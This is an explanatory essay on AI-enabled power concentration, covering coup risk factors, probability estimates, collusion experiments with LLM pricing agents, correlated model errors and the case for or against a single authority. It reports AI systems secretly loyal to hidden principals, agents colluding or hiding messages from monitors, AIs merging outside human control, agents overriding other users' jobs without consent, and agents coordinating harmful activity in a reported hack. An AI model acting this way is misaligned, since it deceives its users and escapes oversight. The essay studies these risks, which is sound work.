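The first of the report's three risk factors is AI that is openly loyal to one leader, meaning that its developers trained it to put that person's orders first. Forethought does not expect this by default, because people will press for systems that obey the law. But that pressure could fail. In Forethought's example, an army replaces soldiers with robots during a confrontation with a foreign power. Developers have trained the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has settled which comes first. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes follow the head of state's illegal orders.

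No one in this example needs to be planning a coup. The head of state has a constitutional claim to command the army, and generals have good reasons to hurry. It is also hard to specify what the robots should do in a constitutional crisis, when a court and a president disagree about what is legal. A rule strict enough to block every coup might also block orders the army ought to obey.

Hidden loyalty is harder to catch. An AI system could appear to serve the government or company that bought it while secretly advancing someone else's interests. Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies most likely to arrange this, because AI systems may come to do most of the work of developing their successors. A secretly loyal system could then build the same loyalty into the next generation, and years later the army could be using AI systems with that loyalty without any official having approved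 it.

In April 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to train a major AI model to deceive its users without anyone noticing. Researchers had trained models to do this, but the deception was crude, and putting it into a major model would have taken many people's work. Forethought expects both obstacles to shrink as AI improves and replaces the staff who might have noticed. Detection will improve too, so the deception may still be caught. Auditors will struggle most if the company they are checking has much better AI than they do, or does not let them see enough of the model and its training data.

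The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest AI. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to fall as costs rise, as AI speeds up the leader's research and as governments consider merging projects for security. Access could also narrow inside each developer. In 2025 many employees had access to a new model months before the public received a more restricted version. Companies will have good reasons to restrict access further for more dangerous models, and few employees would need access once AI does the research. But a chief executive can ask for an exemption, and a president can demand one on grounds of national security.

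Each risk factor makes the others worse. A company leader with exclusive access to the best model could hide a loyalty in an AI system that nobody else's tools would find. An openly loyal AI workforce would hide it without objecting. And a secretly loyal system could create exclusive access by fully helping whoever it secretly serves while doing worse work for everyone else.

The factory town could face the same problems on a much smaller scale if the mediator secretly favoured the factory, or if the factory's agent ran on a far better model than the residents could get. But the town can recover from a bad settlement by taking its next dispute to a different mediator, whereas after a successful coup, the people who could have corrected the mistake no longer have the power to do so.

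*AI-enabled coups*, a shorter post by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), compares their argument with the more familiar one about AI takeover. In both, superhuman AI seizes power, but in a coup it does so for a small group instead of for itself. Anyone who believes that AI could overpower a modern state should therefore take both dangers seriously, and doubts about that possibility apply to both. The post adds that the best route to ruling the world might begin with a coup in the country that leads in AI.

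### An estimate of the odds

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, an article in Forethought's newsletter, Stefan Torges (2026) estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. Torges counts a group as in control if it can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and nobody can remove it. This includes a group that sets the goals of the AI systems running the world and then steps back.

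The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century. It also assumes that developers have solved the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who saw an even chance of both would put the overall risk from these routes at 11 or 12 per cent.

Torges lists the routes by which a small group could take control, gives each a probability range, and adds up the midpoints. The ranges come partly from intuition and partly from a simple model whose inputs are more detailed intuitions. For example, he gives a 2 to 10 per cent chance that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI and its leader takes control of the future. The midpoint of that range, 6 per cent, makes up about a quarter of the total.

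Adding the routes' probabilities together makes sense, because at most one small group can end up in control. Using the midpoint of each range is more doubtful. Someone who thought 3 per cent much more likely than 9 for the autocratic route should put its probability below 6 per cent, and the same could be true of the other ranges. Torges accepts that the total could reasonably be a few points lower. Including less likely routes, such as a takeover by a lone military officer, might raise the total to about 25 per cent.

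Most of the routes start with control of one country, so the estimate also depends on the chance that a country could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. Torges puts this at about 70 per cent but says he is fairly uncertain. If this chance acts as a simple multiplier, a reader who preferred 35 per cent would halve the probability of every route except a deal between the leaders of the most powerful states, which does not depend on one country beating the others. There are no past cases of superintelligence to check these numbers against, so the result mostly reflects one informed person's judgments.

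Torges's ranking of the routes may be more useful than his total. He attributes most of the risk to heads of government. The two largest routes are the autocratic route and a partnership between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company. He puts the routes through company leaders at about 8 per cent, mainly because a company's own government would probably notice its growing power and could step in.

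The distribution of chips gives this ranking some support. No developer used more than about 15 per cent of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, but nearly three quarters of what the world has added since 2022 is in one country. China's share is about 10 per cent, which fits Torges's view that the main obstacle for autocracies is that they are behind. He thinks their ability to build industry quickly could matter more if superintelligence takes longer to arrive.

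Torges deliberately leaves out the slow process that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, in which power concentrates without anyone seizing it. His 23 per cent is therefore not an estimate of the chance that most people lose their influence.

### Would anybody stop them?

Zershaaneh Qureshi questioned these scenarios when interviewing Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, pointing out that large companies already influence politics and that the Industrial Revolution moved wealth towards factory owners, yet neither left a handful of people in charge of everything. Hadshar agrees that she is predicting something unprecedented. If AI never improved beyond its level at the time of the interview, she would expect only moderate concentration, of a kind that has happened before.

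Her answer depends on AI eventually doing most or all human work. A billionaire today finds it hard to turn money into labour, because people have particular skills, refuse some tasks and are hard to organise in very large numbers. With capable AI, the billionaire could buy more chips and run more copies of it. Money would then produce power faster, and that power could bring in more money.

Qureshi also asked whether the argument depends on AI improving extremely fast, and Hadshar thinks it doesn't. Even with slower progress, she expects some developers to be well ahead of others and rich people to have much better access to AI than everyone else. Her argument therefore depends less on the pace of research than Cotra's does. But slower progress would also give competitors time to catch up and legislatures time to act, so extreme concentration should still be less likely.

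Hadshar worries that courts, legislatures and rival companies may not understand what is happening in time to intervene, either because technology is changing too fast or because powerful people are deliberately confusing them. Some of the officials who would have objected may also have lost their jobs to AI.

She describes a version of the United States in which nobody stages a coup. Elections continue, but party insiders use AI systems from large technology companies to help choose the candidates, and the systems favour people who approve of those companies. Hardly anyone has a job, so voters pick whoever offers the best state benefits. A few very rich people set foreign policy and decide where to invest. Torges expects governments to stop a company that is becoming too powerful, but in this scenario there might be no single moment when the danger becomes obvious.

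But the scenario works only if journalists, opposition parties and rival companies all miss the pattern or fail to act on it, even though they would have AI too. Citizens would also have AI and, as Page argues, could use it to check politicians' claims. Such scrutiny is plausible while anyone can run a model only a few months behind the best, but would be much less so if a few people had exclusive access to far stronger models.

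A government may also see the danger and choose not to act. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a White House lunch on 29 September 2026 at which the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment to regulate themselves. The commitment recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' boards. No public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. President Trump also signed the commitment, and Görgen concludes that self-regulation has become state policy.

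The same government put heavy pressure on Anthropic in the Pentagon's dispute with the company over military uses of Claude. The two cases fit Torges's view that officials are in the stronger position, since the government decided how hard to press in each. They give less support to the hope that a government will use its strength to keep power spread out. A president who can discipline AI companies can also form a partnership with one, which is one of the two largest routes on Torges's list.

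Of the possible checks, competition between developers has the most support in the current figures. When several models are of similar quality, a ministry can use one company's system to examine another's, and a town can switch mediators. Forethought considers the risk of a coup much higher when a single project leads the field, but still serious when there are several comparable companies. Competition does little to restrain a head of state who wants obedient systems, because only one company has to agree to provide them.

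## Why many AI agents can still act as one

Competition between developers works as a check only if their systems behave independently. A ministry that uses one company's AI to examine another's learns little when both make the same mistake. Similarly, having ten mediators does little for a town if they all keep their fees high together. The number of agents, or of companies behind them, therefore doesn't measure how widely power is spread. Many agents can act as one because they share a goal, merge, collude, or make the same choices as a result of similar training.

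### Copies that share a goal

Companies gain from growing because they can spread fixed costs over more sales, and two monopolies that merge can supply each other at cost instead of adding a markup. The computer engineer Wei Dai argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that companies nevertheless stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Ten employees form 45 pairs who might disagree or hide things from each other, and a hundred form 4,950. Managers spend their time monitoring staff, and departments compete for budgets.

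Most of these costs would disappear if every worker were a copy of one AI that served the chief executive. Copies with the same goal can ask each other about their limits, because they have no reason to hide them as the factory and its neighbours do. Wei Dai writes that if efficiency were all that mattered, copies of one AI might as well control everything. A country could put its whole economy under such a system, perhaps one that served a supreme leader, and outcompete countries that refused to. Nick Bostrom had made a similar point in his book *Superintelligence*, adding that an AI would have no disgruntled employees for rivals to bribe.

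The argument applies to copies that work for the same principal. If two households rent the same model, their copies may still bargain hard against each other, because each represents its own household. But ten thousand copies that all serve one company should count as one participant in any measure of how power is distributed.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on the essay that, in his experience, large companies struggled less because people disagreed with the company's goals than because its plan was too big for anyone to understand. He added that copies of an AI would also have to share information with each other. Wei Dai replied that a company could run its divisions almost as separate firms, with a chief executive who stepped in only where coordination was useful. Shah came to agree that conflicting interests are the larger problem. Wei Dai remained somewhat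 unsure, because Robin Hanson had remarked that even agents with identical values can coordinate badly.

They disagreed more about the law. Shah pointed out that competition law already stops monopolies from merging, and he saw no strong reason for that to change. He therefore worried mainly about governments that escape their voters' control. Wei Dai replied that a merger of monopolies in different industries might not count as reducing competition, and that countries that blocked such mergers would fall behind. When the Soviet economy seemed to be overtaking the West, many people in the West wanted central planning too. Shah doubted that a less efficient country would be forced to change, since it would survive unless somebody attacked it.

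Nobody has tested this on a large company run by copies of an AI, and Wei Dai concedes that the Soviet case is also a warning against predicting the future from economic theory. The argument also doesn't show by itself that a single ruler would emerge. If several countries had equally good AI, each could reorganise its economy in this way, which would produce several very large blocs.

### Agents that merge

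Agents with different goals can also become one by merging. Wei Dai's mailing-list post *trade or merge?* (2008) compares two AIs with two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to pay for bargaining and enforcement. Merging saves some of those costs but makes it harder to keep managers and staff working in the owners' interest. An AI doesn't have staff with interests of their own, so merging might suit AIs much better than it suits companies.

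Suppose one AI wants as much factory output as possible and another wants clean air. If each can express its goal as a utility function, a formula that scores every outcome, they can build a new AI that maximises a sum of the two scores, weighted by each side's bargaining strength. They might build it at a site that both can watch and hand over their resources to it in stages, so that neither gains much by cheating. The two AIs would then have merged into one agent, possibly without the people or organisations they act for having any say.

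In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Wei Dai uses this to question Hanson's hope that a shared law would protect people's property. AIs that can merge don't need law to keep the peace among themselves, so they would have no reason of their own to preserve it. Dai also sees a threat to human control. An AI that lets a person shut it down or change it seemingly can't merge with one that doesn't. If merging is a big advantage, AIs that accept human control will lose out to those that don't.

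Current AI systems can't merge in this way, and language models have no explicit utility functions to combine. Their ability to coordinate would probably improve gradually, which might give people some warning. Rival developers also have commercial reasons to restrict outside access to their models.

A deal is worth little if either side can break it. If country A had a 90 per cent chance of defeating country B in a war that would cost each of them $1 trillion, both would save money by instead rolling a ten-sided die that gave A the same odds. But A could still attack if it lost the roll, so B's overall chance of defeat would be 99 per cent, and B would refuse to play. AIs that could read each other's code might be able to enforce such a deal, but an AI clever enough to prove that it will keep its word may also be able to fake the proof.

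Weak commitments can also do harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists difficulty in making credible commitments as a risk because it stops agents from reaching deals that would benefit everyone. It also lists dangers of strong commitments, such as extortion and agents locking themselves into mistakes. The factory's neighbours need their agents to be able to make binding deals, but the same ability would make it easier for agents to combine against the neighbours.

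### Agents that collude

Merging is still hypothetical, but researchers have run many experiments on collusion. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as between competing sellers or between an AI and the AI that is supposed to monitor it. Hammond and colleagues distinguish it from miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Agents could collude by hiding messages in ordinary-looking text (steganography).

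Sellers can keep prices high without communicating with each other. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) credits Fish and colleagues with the first experiments on whether language models do this without being designed to. Fish's team told GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit in a market with two sellers. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, and their notes expressed concern about price wars.

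In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested whether this still happens when the sellers use different models. Four agents each sold a similar product that cost 1.00 to make. They set prices simultaneously in each of 200 rounds, could see the previous 20 rounds, and couldn't communicate. Under full competition, each agent would charge 1.33 and make a profit of 0.08, while in a cartel each would charge 2.05 and make 0.20. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four providers, set its reasoning to the minimum, and ran each mixture of models 20 times. In the table, 0 per cent means competitive profits and 100 per cent means cartel profits.

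| Four sellers | Share of the cartel's extra profit | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| All Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| All DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| All GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

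GPT's score is negative because its sellers let prices drift so high that customers stopped buying, not because they competed. Across all the mixtures, including two-and-two markets with GPT that the table leaves out, sellers captured 31 per cent of the extra profit, against 40 per cent in markets with a single model. That difference could easily be chance. Buyers did much better in the market with one seller of each model. This was the only mixture whose effect remained significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons, and then only on one of two tests.

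Gemini always opened at 3.00, higher than any other model's average opening price. Prices fell for about 30 rounds, and in markets without GPT they then mostly stopped moving, so a market that started high tended to stay high. DeepSeek's sellers priced a few cents below Gemini's and earned more. A regulator who went after the firm that raised the price would therefore be targeting one that gained less than its rival.

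Economists usually explain collusion by the fear of punishment. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, model two sellers who keep the price high until one undercuts, after which both charge the competitive price for ever. Lee's market can show what this requires. A seller who cuts to 1.50 while the others charge 2.05 earns 0.34 instead of 0.20, a gain of 0.14. If the others then return to competitive prices for good, the seller loses 0.12 in every later round. With each round's profit worth δ times that of the round before, the cut doesn't pay if

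0.12 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.14,

which means that δ must be at least about 0.54. A seller who cares less than that about the future will undercut.

In their own experiments with agents built on DeepSeek-R1, Keppo and colleagues found that two patient agents kept prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. The gap fell to 10 per cent when one agent pursued only immediate profit, and to 7 per cent when one had less data on its rival's past prices. With three patient sellers, prices were 36 per cent above the competitive level, but the gap fell to 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the larger one led and the smaller one followed.

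Some forms of deliberate diversity therefore work against collusion, but mixing models from different brands does not do so reliably. Fear of punishment may not explain Lee's results, though. Prices stayed high largely because the sellers had stopped reacting to each other. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude did so 18 per cent of the time.

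How a firm sets up its agent also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents could keep prices high when they chose one price per round from the full price history, including their rival's prices. When two agents instead received summaries and chose a range of prices, with a probability for each, every 25 or 50 rounds, competition between them drove prices down towards the competitive level. An auditor who examined only the model and its instructions would miss this difference in setup.

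Competition law may have trouble with all of these cases, because it generally requires an agreement and these agents never made one. Lee describes a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who ran pairs of agents from the same and different providers 90 times under each set of rules. Outside enforcement reduced collusion, but a ban in the agents' instructions did not. Keppo and colleagues, however, found that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion, so such instructions may work for some models. There is less evidence from real markets. Margins at German petrol stations rose after both rivals in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

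Sellers can also divide a market between them. In another experiment Lee describes, two firms run by GPT agents could each sell two products, and each stopped selling the one its rival could make more cheaply. Both firms remained in the market, but buyers of each product had only one seller.

The agents in Lee's experiment had no private channel. The confidential mediators that Forethought proposes would provide one, which is why Forethought warns about price-fixing and coups. It still expects some versions to do more good than harm, partly because the rest of society could use them to organise against the plotters. The pricing experiments can't settle that question, because holding a price steady is very different from joining a coup.

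### Different models that make the same mistakes

Agents can also act alike without cooperating. If AI arbitrators in a thousand towns misread the same clause in the same way, the effect is much the same as if one arbitrator had decided every case. A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this correlated behaviour matters.

Suppose N agents each give an estimate, and each estimate has variance v. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two agents, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) derives the effective number of agents by noting that the average of their estimates has a variance of v[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N. The average of independent estimates would have a variance of v divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives

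effective number = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With 100 agents and a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the effective number of independent agents is 100/50.5, or about two. Adding more agents barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is two in this case.

| Agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.39 | ρ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
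| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.52 among five models that classified software, which made them equivalent to 1.6 independent evaluations. The column for 0.39 matches a test in Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), in which nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another in 1,000 cases. A hundred people had also judged each case. The nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority agreed with the human majority 72 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have agreed with it about 94 per cent of the time. The best single model did almost as well as the whole panel. All nine models were wrong in 51 cases, while fewer than one such case would be expected by chance.

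Pairs of models from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than pairs from different developers, and the most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that, on a large set of benchmark questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer about 60 per cent of the time, and sharing a developer raised that figure by only two percentage points. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, so models may not become more independent as they improve.

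AI models also tend to make the same mistakes in law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but a vote couldn't identify which one. A town that appointed a panel of 15 AI arbitrators might get worse decisions than if it appointed only the best one.

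However, the formula describes how much an average varies, and a majority vote can be more accurate than the effective number would lead one to expect. Suppose each of 100 agents is wrong 20 per cent of the time. In half of all cases they copy a single verdict, and in the rest they judge independently. Their correlation is 0.5, so their effective number is about two. But when they judge independently, the majority would almost never be wrong, so the group would err in only about 10 per cent of all cases. Adding more agents could not lower that figure, because they would copy the same verdict too. The panels in the two studies gained much less from voting than this.

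Another question is whether one company's model can catch another's mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two AI models each accept 10 per cent of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same 1 per cent. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open-weight models, using a method that reads a model's internal state, and measured a correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. At those correlations, the two models would both accept 4.2 per cent and 3.3 per cent of false claims respectively. The share that both models accepted in the study fell only from 9.8 per cent for same-family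 pairs to 8.9 per cent for different-family pairs, and a second method showed a slight rise. A ministry that checks one company's AI with another's should therefore pay at least as much attention to the checker's accuracy as to who made it.

An auditor can find some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers by checking whether models contradict themselves. If two models both label "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" as true, both have made a mistake. But this check misses models that consistently label the false claim as true and the true one as false.

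Choosing models for their differences helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by compressing their answers to the same 100 open-ended questions. If two models' answers compress much better together than separately, the models probably produce text in similar ways. On other tests, groups of five models chosen to be dissimilar and deciding by majority vote gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. Most of the errors remained, and the tests didn't cover agents that use tools or act over many steps.

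Tieman and Markou cite the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, as a case of such agents failing together. Hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused. Human groups conform too, but Kohli estimates that ten people doing the same judging task would count as four to six independent votes. An office that replaces ten human reviewers with a hundred AI agents could therefore have fewer independent opinions than before.

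## The arguments for one coordinating authority and for many

If a hundred agents can behave like one, having many agents does not guarantee that power will stay distributed. Putting one authority openly in charge may then seem better, especially since a world of many independent powers has its own dangers.

### What a single authority could prevent

Two countries that fear each other may both build weapons that neither would want if the other held back. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, argues that a single authority at the highest level could solve such problems, which many independent powers may be unable to solve. Such an authority could end arms races, stop one country or group from using a technological lead to take most of the world's resources, and restrain competition that slowly rewards traits nobody values.

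His later paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), adds technologies that would let a few people destroy a great deal. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Banning the research would only have delayed the discovery, and no government could have collected all the glass. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million (8,000 people in a world of 8 billion) would use such a weapon whatever the punishment.

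Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake, and people have a wide range of motives. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

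Bostrom estimates that changing people's motives enough to halve the number willing to use a new weapon would cut the risk by only 5 to 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether the weapon would need a thousand willing users or just one. The remaining options are policing that stops people before they act and a global authority that can compel states. Some dangers would require both, because a man-made pandemic could start in a single state that refused to watch its citizens. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones while AI checks the recordings, and calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

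Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether such powers would do more good than harm. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. AI could strengthen the argument by giving ordinary people expert help with dangerous biology, and it makes mass surveillance cheaper. It could also weaken the argument by speeding up the development of vaccines and other defences. AI weakens one premise of the argument about war, because rival countries might be able to disarm without a common ruler if a confidential AI monitor could show each that the other was keeping a treaty.

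A single authority also saves effort. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, point out that a centre needs only one link to each party. The factory's 10,000 neighbours would need 10,000 links to a centre, but almost 100 million if they all dealt with each other directly, counting each direction separately. With AI agents, each link takes much less effort, which reduces the saving.

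### Experiments with one agent and with many

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tests whether people get better results when one agent serves all of them or when each has their own. It compares the two arrangements in four settings where users compete for a shared resource. In one, 4 to 16 researchers have jobs to run overnight on a computing budget that cannot cover all the jobs. In another, four programmers need their changes tested before a software release, but there is not enough time to test everything. In a third, urgent patients call a clinic whose calendar is full, so the clinic has to reschedule someone else's routine appointment.

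The table lists results for Claude Opus 5 first, then Claude Sonnet 5. The first two rows show the share of the best achievable value, and the clinic row shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Setting | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | One agent per user, after the best fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overnight computing | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% | Better than one agent for everyone with 4 or 8 users |
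| Software release | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% | 97%, 97% |
| Clinic | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% | 95%, 92% |

The separate agents could message each other in all of these tests. Without messaging, results in the overnight setting fell to 7 and 2 per cent. In the fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged a shared meal or trip, a single agent honoured one user's particular request about twice as often as separate agents did.

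The teams failed in different ways. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything in the overnight setting fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. The personal assistants nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before the message reached it. When each order was blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73 per cent of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when they were run again without the change.

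These fixes make the results weaker evidence for a single authority than they first appear. In the hardest version of the software test, adding a leader with no guidance on priorities made the teams do worse, cutting Opus 5's score from 65 to 38 per cent. Opus 5 agents scored 97 per cent without a leader when they knew the release manager's order of priority, so their main problem had been the lack of an agreed ranking. A release manager can set that ranking for a software team, but people in a society have to argue over theirs, and whoever settles it holds much of the power.

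The scores also don't measure how agents treated each other. In the overnight setting, agents built on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 4 and 7 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A coordinator that overrides people can therefore look better on a measure of total value.

In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), all the agents worked for the same principal. A team of nine had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient,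 and the agents had to choose between safety and money. In a second task, they had to choose between attracting readers to a news service and keeping misinformation out of it.

The ordinary teams chose less safely than a single agent. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the ordinary team's safety score, across five Claude models. The score is the share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

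| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with a written safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the whole system's safety and allowed to change anyone's code. Srinivasan and colleagues checked whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Agents in the ordinary teams did these things less often, and sometimes treated the harm they saw as somebody else's job. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between teams and single agents on sepsis, but only 16 per cent on news. The researchers only observed these behaviours, so the percentages don't prove what caused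 the gap.

A more capable model didn't reliably help. Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on sepsis, at 59 points, and the smallest on news, at 3.

A project manager already divided up the work in these teams and handed each programmer a part, but this centralisation did not ensure that anyone looked after the result. The remedy was to make one agent responsible for safety and give it enough authority to act. A further test, on writing consulting proposals, used Claude Opus 4.1 teams with an independent ethics lead outside the normal chain of command, an arrangement closer to a separation of powers than to a single ruler. Those teams scored higher on ethics than a single agent did.

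Both studies used small groups and tasks with scores the researchers had defined. The coordinator had no interests of its own in either study, so the results show how much a loyal coordinator can help, but not what happens when a coordinator is disloyal.

### Would enough computing answer Hayek?

Hayek thought that even a loyal planner would fail for lack of knowledge. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argues that much of what an economy needs to know concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which ships are sailing half empty. Statistics cannot give a planner this knowledge, because they lump together things that differ in location and quality. Prices convey enough of it for people to adjust. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users save tin without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.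 Hayek concludes that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot".

*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) restates the conditions behind the argument: no single mind has all the relevant data, much of it concerns particular circumstances, and it often changes too quickly for a centre to collect and use. AI makes all three conditions less certain to hold.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model a headquarters and its local managers, such as a café chain and the people who run each café. If managers cannot pass their knowledge to headquarters, the business produces more when they own the cafés, because ownership gives them more reason to put in effort. AI changes this by turning unspoken knowledge into data that headquarters can copy, and by letting headquarters process more data.

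Let N be the number of cafés and K the number that headquarters can process. Let λ be how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the cafés, and α the share of that effort's value that would remain if the manager worked without headquarters. If the managers are alike and their knowledge can move, central ownership is more efficient whenever

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

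With 100 cafés, an α of 0.2 and a headquarters that can process only 20 of them, central ownership is sure to win only if coordination makes effort more than six times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters process all 100, a factor of just over 1.2 is enough. Central ownership can also win below these thresholds.

Companies began using computers to centralize decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each would stock. But these companies plan inside a market, where they can see what suppliers charge and lose customers to competitors when they plan badly. Their success is better evidence that central planning works within large firms than that it would work for a single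 planner with no outside prices to consult.

Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, compared a planner with two kinds of market in simulated economies of 150 sectors. The planner's average welfare loss was 0.10 to 0.11, against 0.27 to 0.31 for the markets. But the planner used a full map of which industries supply which, and the firms did not. In a typical simulated economy, 41 per cent of sectors had no firms. The program also fixed the planner's rights violations at zero. Fernández Salguero lists these flaws and says that the result does not establish that planning is superior.

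*A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (2026) proves that no computer program can determine, for every possible economy and policy goal, whether an allocation of resources exists that would achieve the goal. This limits a central planner less than it may seem to, because a planner needs good answers only for one real economy, and markets don't solve the general problem either.

A better defence of Hayek is that some of the knowledge doesn't exist until people act. Acemoglu (2023) reads him as claiming that markets also discover and even produce new information. The parents near the factory may not know what they would accept until they have a real offer to consider, even if a central AI could read every child's medical records and estimate what clean air is worth to each household. The factory's owners also have a reason to exaggerate what cleaner production would cost, and faster computers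 don't remove that reason.

Computing power therefore solves much of the processing problem Hayek raised, and a growing part of the problem of moving knowledge to a centre. It helps less with knowledge that people create by choosing or have reasons to hide. Zou similarly accepts in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning, but says Hayek's argument survives.

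AI also helps people make decisions locally, because headquarters can use it to share knowledge with them. Krier expects personal agents to make bargaining between individuals easy enough to replace some central decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that rare cases and communication delays will still favour local decisions, and that AI systems may create more situations that no plan foresaw, but they expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy. If they are right, opponents of a single authority will need arguments that hold even if it allocates goods well.

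### When the authority is wrong

One such reason is that any authority makes mistakes. Bostrom writes that when a single state adopts a ruinous policy, the damage is limited because its people can emigrate, rivals can overtake it or intervene, and reformers can point to countries that are doing better. None of this would work against a bad world authority, because there would be nowhere else to go and nothing to compare it with.

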